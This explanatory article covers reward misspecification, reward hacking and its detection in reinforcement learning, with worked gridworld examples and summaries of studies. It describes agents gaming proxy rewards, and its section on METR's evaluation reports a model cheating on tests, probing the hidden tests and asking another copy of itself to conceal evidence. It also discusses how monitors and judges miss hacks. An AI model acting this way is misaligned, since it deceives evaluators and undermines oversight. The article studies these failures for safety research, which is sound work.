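# Reward misspecification, hidden failures in learned policies, and the measurement of robustness margins

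## What reward measures and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and drive simulated cars.

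An agent that earns high reward can still behave unsafely. Its designers may have left something out of the reward, a high average reward may hide a few disasters, or nobody may have tested the agent in the situations where it fails. Finding these failures is a separate task from training, and so is measuring how much error or disturbance a trained agent can tolerate before it fails.

### A small navigation task

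In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid of five rows and five columns. It starts in the middle cell of the left-hand column, the goal is the middle cell of the right-hand column, and lava fills the three cells between them. On each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of similar small test environments. In several of them, reaching the goal gave a reward of +50 and ended the run, each step gave −1, and a run lasted at most 100 steps. The example here uses the same numbers and assumes that entering the lava ends the run with a reward of −50.

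The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. On this floor it is the agent's cell, since nothing else changes; for a robot arm it would include the angle and speed of every joint. The *action* is the move the agent makes. A *transition function* $T$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state if the outcome is random. A *reward function* $R$ gives the reward for taking an action in a state. Together with a rule for where runs start and a discount factor (explained below), these form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

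A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives its general form as a probability distribution over actions for each state. A deterministic policy is the special case with one action per state.

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. On the lava floor, the quickest route to the goal is one step up, four right and one down, which takes the agent along the edge of the lava. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), this route returns 50 − 6 = 44. A wider route of two steps up, four right and two down keeps an empty row between the agent and the lava for most of the way and returns 42. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the returns are about 41.7 and 38.9, so discounting widens the gap from 2 to about 2.8. Where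 chance affects the run, the relevant quantity is the expected return $J(\pi)$, the average return over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs the agent, shifts the policy towards actions that came before high returns, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of runs. The agent still takes some random actions so that it tries things it would otherwise miss. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network or comes from a network's estimates of future return, and nobody can simply read the rule off the network's parameters. The search is also not guaranteed to end at the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat it as a process that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher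 reward, and they point out that better optimisation often changes behaviour in unexpected ways.

### The proxy and the true objective

The reward on the lava floor penalises falling in but not walking along the edge. Suppose the designers also object to walking there, because the real machine would overheat, and would put the harm at 2 points for each of the three cells that border the pool from above. The score that includes this harm is the *true objective*, and the reward that the agent trains on is the *proxy reward*. The short route scores 44 under the proxy reward but 38 under the true objective, while the longer route scores 42 under both. Training will therefore push the agent towards the short route, even though it is worse under the true objective.

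Skalse and colleagues turn this kind of reversal into a definition. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected return under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that moving from one policy to the other gains on one reward and loses on the other. The two scores for the lava floor meet the condition. *Reward hacking* is the behaviour that can follow, in which the agent gains proxy reward at the expense of the true objective.

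Hackability covers any reversal, however slight, and doesn't specify how badly a policy must do to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets this threshold by comparison with a base policy. In its traffic example, the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and the base policy is typical human driving. A policy that optimises the proxy but gets less true reward than human drivers counts as reward hacking.

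In both examples, someone could write down the true objective. Leike and colleagues could too, because they had built the environments. Each environment had a reward $R$ that the agent received and a second function $R^*$, hidden from the agent, that scored how well it did what the designers wanted. Outside such test beds, $R^*$ is usually only implicit in what the designers hope to see, so it is hard to check $R$ against it.

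### How high reward and unsafe behaviour coexist

The short route past the lava is a case of omission. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, while the reward function gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth 2, the same reward function would do no harm. If the robot can clean all three rooms, doing so maximizes both the reward and the value to the owner. The equal weights cause harm when the robot has to choose, for example because its battery will last for the kitchen or for the other two rooms but not for all three.

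Rare failures can go unnoticed even when the reward is correct. Suppose the lava floor is slippery, and one run in 10,000 slides into the pool. The average return drops by about 0.01 from 44, which is too little to notice, and a tester who watches 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that earned reward for standing without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it still fell about once in every 110,000 runs.

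Reward also doesn't measure how a policy behaves in states that testing never reaches. If every test on the lava floor begins in the usual starting cell, the policy could do anything along the bottom row without losing a point. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the states that an agent's own policy leads to from those it does not. On a common benchmark, the networks they examined made poor decisions in states only slightly different from the familiar ones, even though nobody had chosen those states to make the networks fail. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lava lake by a bridge and then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower. Although the reward was correct throughout, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 in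 the altered layout. The agents behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for an entire run.

Those agents lost their competence in the new layout, but an agent can also stay competent and pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which the agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that an agent which capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily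 bad states, so this failure may be worse than incompetence.

Leike and colleagues call a mismatch between $R$ and $R^*$ a specification problem, and a failure with $R = R^*$ a robustness problem. They think the difference matters because robustness problems tend to correct themselves, since a more robust agent would probably collect more reward, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to repair it. This seems right only for failures that the agent encounters during training. One fall in 110,000 runs provides very little signal to learn from, and a state that the agent never enters provides none, so it is still necessary to search for failures when the reward is correct.

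### Policy and environment as a single map

Return compresses a whole run into one number. To learn about states that the tests miss, it helps to look at the motion itself. Fix the policy once training is over, switch off its random exploration, and assume for the moment that chance plays no part in the environment either. Policy and environment together then form a *closed-loop system* in which each state determines the next. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write it as

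$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k) = T(s_k, \pi(s_k)).$$

The policy $\pi$ takes the state $s_k$ to an action, and the environment $T$ takes that state and that action to the next state. Applying $f$ over and over produces the run. The *flow map* $\Phi$ is $f$ applied a fixed number of times, say $N$:

$$\Phi(s_0) = f^N(s_0) = f(f(\cdots f(s_0)\cdots)).$$

It takes a starting state directly to the state $N$ steps later.

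With the map in hand one can ask where runs end. On a grid the answer is exact, as Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, explains. There are finitely many states, so a run must sooner or later come back to one it has already visited. Each state has a single successor, so from then on the run repeats the same loop for ever. The loop may consist of one state that maps to itself, which is how Dash treats the goal. Each loop $A$ is an *attractor*, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of all states that lead into it:

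$$B(A) = \{\, s : f^t(s) \in A \text{ for some } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

Every state on the grid belongs to exactly one basin. In a continuous space, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, a run may approach an attractor $A$ without reaching it. The basin of $A$ then contains the states whose runs come arbitrarily close to $A$ and stay close. Some runs may never settle.

Suppose the policy for the lava floor follows the short route from the usual start, but from any cell in the bottom row it goes to the left-hand corner and then moves back and forth endlessly between the two cells there. The floor has 22 cells free of lava. If the 17 outside the bottom row all lead to the goal, the goal's basin covers 77 per cent of them, and the other five lead to the two-cell loop, a *spurious attractor*. A run from the bottom row uses up its 100 steps and returns −100. A run from the usual start returns 44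 every time, so a tester who starts only there will report that the policy is perfect.

The goal's basin is the set of states from which a run eventually ends at the goal, but a test allows only a limited number of steps. Dash therefore distinguishes the basin from the set of states that reach the goal within that limit. A run that starts in the basin can still count as a failure if it is too slow.

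We can also check whether runs from neighbouring states stay close together by comparing $\Phi(s)$ with $\Phi(s')$ for two starting states $s$ and $s'$ one cell apart. From the usual start, the agent passes above the lava. Suppose that from the cell directly below that start, the policy takes it below the lava. After three steps the two runs are three cells apart, counted along the grid, and after six both have reached the goal. Separation over a short window therefore shows where a small error changes the agent's path, but it does not imply failure. Whether the change does harm depends on what lies on the new path.

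All of this assumes that transitions are deterministic. If the floor is slippery, a state can lead to several successors, each with its own probability, and a single starting state may lead to more than one attractor. Nasir and Zenati leave such systems to future work.

### What a robustness margin is

A *robustness margin* is the amount of error or disturbance that a policy tolerates before it fails. The short route past the lava has almost no margin, since one wrong step down beside the pool ends the run. On the wide route, one wrong step down puts the agent in the empty row, where a sensible policy can still recover, and the agent reaches the lava only if it takes a second wrong step down immediately afterward. The wide route earns 2 points less return, so ranking the two policies by proxy return puts the more fragile one first.

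There are several such margins because an error can affect the agent's starting position, its sensor readings, its action, or the environment itself, as when somebody moves the bridge. Failure can mean that the agent enters the lava, never reaches its goal, or loses more return than its operators will accept. The margin also depends on whether the error is random or the worst possible. Beside the pool, the worst single action is always fatal on the short route, while a single random action points down into the lava only one time in four.

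| Question | Measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a run end in disaster? | Probability of failure | Chance per run, from 0 to 1 |
| How many runs get stuck away from the goal? | Share of runs trapped | Fraction of runs, or of starting states |
| How quickly do neighbouring runs move apart? | Rate of separation | Exponential rate per step |
| How many wrong actions in a row can the policy absorb? | Number of wrong actions | A count, for a stated acceptable loss of return |
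| How large a disturbance does the policy provably withstand? | Size of disturbance | The unit of whatever the disturbance changes, such as metres or radians |

Strictly speaking, only the number of wrong actions and the size of disturbance are margins. The probability of failure and the share of runs trapped describe how a policy performs under the conditions chosen for sampling. A rate of separation becomes a margin once someone also sets a limit on how far apart two runs may end. Unlike the other measures, the size of disturbance needs a proof, and someone must check the proof's assumptions against the real system. Sampling cannot replace that proof because, as Leike and colleagues say of their own environments, tests can reveal a problem but can never establish that none exists.

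## Checking whether the reward matches the aim

The lava floor was an easy case, because someone had already put a number on the harm of walking beside the pool. With a real system, nobody can compare the reward with the aim until somebody writes the aim down. The check goes as follows:

1. Write the true objective as a quantity that one can calculate from a recorded run. It may be too slow or expensive to calculate throughout training, as long as someone can afford it afterwards.
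2. Train a series of policies on the proxy reward, some of them for longer or with larger networks, so that they differ in how hard they optimise it.
3. Score each finished policy on both the proxy and the true objective.
4. Look for a point where the proxy score goes on rising while the true score falls, and watch recorded runs from both sides of it.

Writing down the objective can take several people and several attempts. For *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), three researchers and two industry practitioners proposed true objectives for 15 environments. They rated the proposals over three rounds, and a proposal needed at least 4 points out of 5 from 80 per cent of the panel, or four of the five experts. They settled on measures of game completion for Atari games and energy efficiency for simulated robots. A panel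 can still agree on the wrong objective, but this process helps its members find out early where they disagree.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran this check on rewards they had deliberately made faulty. Skalse and colleagues describe the paper as the first peer-reviewed work they knew of that focused specifically on reward hacking.

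Pan and colleagues used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy set the acceleration of a few cars, while the many others followed a standard model of human driving. The second environment was a simulated COVID epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The policy received each day's test results but not the true number of infections, and it could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. The third environment was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. In the fourth, the policy chose a dose of insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with Type 1 diabetes.

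They sorted the faults into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. An *ontological* error replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as travel time with average speed. A *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into side streets.

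| Environment | True objective | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
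| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low expected cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

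For each pair of rewards, Pan and colleagues trained policies on the proxy and varied the width and depth of the networks, so that the largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors, and the single scope error. In four of those five, the fall came abruptly at a certain size, along with a visible change in the policy's behavior. They called this a *phase transition*. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error by danger, but they show that a faulty reward often does no harm at the network sizes someone happens to test.

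A tester who scored only the smaller networks and extrapolated the trend would have approved all four rewards that later failed abruptly. Pan and colleagues also concluded that extrapolating trends can miss such failures. Testing more closely spaced sizes helps locate a jump, but results from the largest network tested still provide no evidence about a larger one.

Increasing the size of the network is also only one way to make an agent more capable. In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to a coarse or a fine grid. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the policy better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered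 the true one. The proxy in that experiment penalized jerky movement too little, which appears to be the same fault that caused no fall in the true reward when only the size of the network changed. A reward that passes the check for one kind of capability should therefore be checked again for the others.

Recordings of a policy's behavior matter as well as its scores. The larger epidemic policies imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers judged this politically damaging because the public would have seen few signs of illness when the restrictions began, and the proxy did not account for that damage. Under the Riverraid proxy that discouraged shooting, better players survived longer and scored more points, so the proxy mostly served its purpose. But some agents exploited a bug that froze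 the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which let them collect reward for surviving without shooting.

This check, the first step of the procedure, can only find a mismatch with the objective that somebody chose, and two studies of glucose control chose different objectives. Pan and colleagues trained on health risk and took the true objective to be the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same kind of simulated patient, but its true reward is the patient's health, and its proxy puts too much weight on saving money on insulin. A policy that spends freely on insulin to keep the patient safe would fail the check in Pan and colleagues'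 study and could pass it in *Correlated Proxies*.

### The car that never merges

In the best-known case from Pan and colleagues, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The true objective was mainly a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp so that highway traffic could flow freely.

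Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose there are ten cars on a stretch of one kilometre, and when all ten merge they drive at 20 metres per second. The average speed is 20. If one car stops on the ramp and the other nine drive at 25, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 25 + 0}{10} = 22.5.$$

The proxy has improved by an eighth even though one car never arrives. When everyone merges, each car takes 50 seconds to travel the kilometre. With one car stopped, the other nine take 40 seconds each while the tenth waits. After ten minutes, the average time spent so far is (9 × 40 + 600) / 10 = 96 seconds, and it rises by 6 seconds with every further minute.

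Stopping one car raises the average speed if the other nine travel faster than 200/9 (about 22.2) metres per second. Merging earns more than stopping under both rewards below that speed, but under only one of them above it. A designer who had seen only ordinary traffic would have had little reason to look for this threshold, since human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp.

### Why a high correlation gives no assurance

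The correlation between proxy and true reward depends on the states used to calculate it, and those states depend on the policy that produced them. Optimisation changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states, where the correlation may not hold. A high correlation therefore cannot replace the whole procedure.

This effect is most extreme on the lava floor. A cautious policy follows the wide route, where the proxy reward and the true reward are identical at every step, so their correlation there is exactly 1. The two rewards differ only in the three cells along the edge of the pool, which the cautious policy never enters. An agent that trains on the proxy will enter all three, and its true score drops from 42 to 38.

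Correlation also doesn't detect a constant gap between the two rewards. Suppose that all runs follow the short route, but some waste a few steps away from the pool. Each wasted step lowers both rewards by one point, so the correlation across runs is again 1, but every run is 6 points worse than its reward indicates.

For each network size, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs for two saved versions of the policy, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one from the point where the proxy reward peaked. The correlation was lower for the trained version but still high, and reward hacking still occurred. Of the environments they tested, only the highway merge with speed in place of commute time showed a negative correlation. That pairing also showed some of the worst hacking, while some very highly correlated pairs showed none. A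 low correlation is therefore a good reason to distrust a proxy, but the finished policies still need scoring even when the correlation is high.

### What the formal definitions imply

Skalse and colleagues define a hackable pair of rewards relative to a particular set of policies. If the set contains every policy the agent could follow, including those that choose actions at random, almost every pair is hackable. They proved that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

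If policies can toss a coin at the start of a run and remember the result, an unhackable pair of rewards must be equivalent, provided neither reward is constant across policies. To see why, suppose that such a pair is unhackable. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. We can rescale each reward to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. A policy that follows the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise scores $\lambda$ on both scales. If another policy's two scores differed, say 0.6 under the proxy and 0.4 under the true objective, we could compare it with the fair coin ($\lambda = 0.5$), which scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the coin to that policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, which would make the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore have the same score on both scales, so the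 two rewards are equivalent.

For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues used a different proof, based on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The result holds even if one considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

It does not hold for a finite list of policies. In the earlier example of the robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, suppose each room is now worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot cannot raise its proxy reward while lowering the owner's total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

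The definition is a poor pass-or-fail test for a reward function, because almost every imperfect proxy fails it when all policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. Someone with ten finished policies can check all 45 pairs for reversals.

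The definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which takes its threshold from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, also restricts which rewards count as proxies. A reward $\tilde R$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$ only if the two correlate over the states and actions that the base policy produces:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

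Here $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. A policy $\pi$ that optimises $\tilde R$ is reward hacking if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases, such as training an agent on the exact negative of the true reward. The true reward would fall, but nobody would call its negative a reasonable proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition for its proofs and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

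The two definitions can disagree on the lava floor. The pair of rewards there is hackable, but under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, an agent on the short route is reward hacking only if its true score of 38 is lower than the base policy's. It is reward hacking if the base policy takes the wide route, which scores 42, but not if the base policy is a clumsy operator who averages 30. This threshold suits an engineer deciding whether to replace an existing system, but it is lenient when that system is bad.

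The paper tests the definition in five environments, three of which come from Pan and colleagues. The fourth is chatbot training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model of people's preferences supplies the reward. The fifth is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy reward also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better in every environment.

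| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it produced a policy worse than the base policy. One entry is missing because of how the chatbot's true reward was defined. A larger and more robust preference model stood in for it, and the researchers did not train on that model because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The third step of the check, scoring the finished policies, is therefore only as reliable as the stand-in for the true objective.

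*Correlated Proxies* also contains a bound on how far the true reward can fall. It depends on how different the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the *occupancy measure* of a policy, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Write $\Delta$ for the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\tilde\Delta$ for its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

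$$\Delta \ \ge\ \frac{\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}} - 1$ over what the new policy does. Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If on average it does things twice as often as the base policy did them, then $\chi^2 = 1$ and the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it does them five times as often, then $\chi^2 = 4$, the right-hand side is −0.25, and the bound no longer rules out a loss. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never did, such as walking along the edge of the lava, the bound doesn't apply at all.

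Using the bound requires $r$, and estimating $r$ requires some measurements of the true reward on the base policy's own runs. After that, the new policy's proxy score and behaviour are enough. The same quantity can serve as a penalty during training. Training with this penalty raised the true reward from the base policy's −2,280 to −1,150 in the traffic environment, and from −72,600 to −47,600 in the glucose environment. In the pandemic environment, the gain over the base policy was small.

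### Detection without the true reward

Often nobody can score finished policies on the true objective, or can do so only occasionally. A monitor must then find reward hacking from other evidence, and the training record alone is not enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for language models trained against an automatic verifier, a program that grades each response. The record contains the prompts, the responses, the verifier's rewards and the changes to the policy. The same record can fit two different accounts of which responses are really correct, one with hacks and one without. Training depends only on the verifier, so it runs identically in both cases. A deterministic monitor that sees only the record therefore makes the same decision in both, and must be wrong in one of them. A monitor can still do well in practice, but it needs information the record lacks, such as a policy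 that people have already checked, tests kept out of training, or knowledge of what the task was for.

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly for detecting problematic policies. They trained 74 policies of different sizes on five faulty rewards, estimated each policy's true reward, and labelled the policy acceptable or problematic, leaving out the ambiguous ones. For each of the five tasks, they also chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward as the *trusted policy*. The detector received the trusted policy and an unknown one, and had to rate how suspicious the unknown one was.

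The detectors they tried compare actions. Each detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, computes how probable each action is under the unknown policy and under the trusted one in the same state. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities using a standard measure, either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and then takes the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

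Pan and colleagues reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and a perfect detector would score 100 per cent.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
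|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the merge where cars stop on the ramp, the two detectors that use a mean do little better than guessing, and on the epidemic the mean Jensen–Shannon detector does slightly worse than guessing. The detector that uses the range of the Hellinger distance does very well on the epidemic, possibly because the problematic policies differ from the trusted one mainly at the few moments when they tighten restrictions early, and a mean over 200 days dilutes those moments. Someone who didn't know the fault in advance would not know which detector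 to pick.

The samples are also tiny. Pairing 6 problematic policies with 7 acceptable ones gives 42 pairs, so 45.2 per cent means 19 pairs were in the right order and 88.1 per cent means 37 were. The first task has 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

Comparing actions state by state also has a weakness, because it can miss small differences that add up over many steps. In the insulin example from *Correlated Proxies*, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step looks almost the same in each comparison, but the patient's glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states that the two policies reach would reveal the difference.

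Shihab and colleagues took a broader approach in 2025, using six detectors for different kinds of hacking. Some need only the run itself, such as one that flags unusual sequences of three actions and another that flags scores far outside the normal range. Two others also need someone to supply the true reward throughout the run. The detector for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and the detector for proxy optimisation raises an alarm when the correlation between them drops by more than 0.5.

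The researchers reported a precision of 78.4 per cent (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 81.7 per cent (the share of hacking episodes that the system caught). Both figures come from 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled by hand, and the researchers used the same episodes to choose the alarm thresholds by cross-validation. For the other 13,091 episodes, they used agreement among three detectors as the label, which they admitted was circular. In January 2026 they revised the paper, extended it to language models and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Stress-testing an evaluator means changing something that should not affect quality and checking whether the score changes. If a longer answer with the same content gets a higher score, the evaluator is rewarding length, and a policy can exploit that. Such a test can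 expose a weakness before any policy exploits it, but it covers only the changes that the tester thought of.

### Language models as suspects and as judges

In programming tasks, tests hidden from the model can stand in for the true objective. A hack should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in such tasks, includes cases where a model tried to cheat and failed even the visible tests. Anyone who examines only the solutions that passed will miss those attempts.

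Another language model can also be asked whether a transcript shows reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) converted 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets to one format, including some from environments with deliberately planted hacks. It then asked six general-purpose models, without special training, to estimate the probability of hacking in 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. AUROC over the pooled responses ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The best two models with complete results were right about 93 per cent of the time.

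The pooled figures combine datasets on which the judges performed very differently. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long transcripts in which a model uses tools to work on a task over many turns. On these, the four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The long transcripts are the closest to how people now use such agents. Quan and colleagues caution that length, type of task and labelling method all change together between the datasets, so the drop has no single established cause. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, did better on the long transcripts, though it wrongly flagged 35 per cent of clean responses overall.

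Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. Removing the suspect model's written reasoning from the transcripts raised a small Qwen model's score from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered the larger Qwen Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. Training the small model as a detector helped on five of six unseen datasets but lowered its AUROC by 0.140 on the sixth. A team that wants to rely on such a judge should therefore test it on transcripts from its own system, in the exact form the judge will receive.

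Even the judge with the fewest false alarms, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of clean responses. If 10 runs in 1,000 were hacks, it would raise about 22 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may judge better.

A recent evaluation shows how much can depend on such judgements. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The proxy is the score on the tasks, and the true objective is the ability to do the work. METR counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task the model hid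 code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
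| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | none given |

The same runs of the same model thus give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. Counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly, and it depends on METR having caught every attempt, since undetected cheating still counts as success. METR regards none of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

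METR found it mildly reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions there. But OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model shows far fewer incidents, it may have stopped cheating or learned to evade the monitors. METR says that evaluators cannot tell which before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

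## Searching for rare failures that average return hides

As on the slippery lava floor, an average can hide rare accidents even when the reward is correct. Suppose a policy scores 250 in 99.9 per cent of its runs and crashes in the other 0.1 per cent, for a score of −100. Its mean return is

$$0.999 \times 250 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 249.65,$$

only 0.35 less than if it never crashed. A tester who watches 100 runs will see no crash about 90 per cent of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$), and the average will then be exactly 250.

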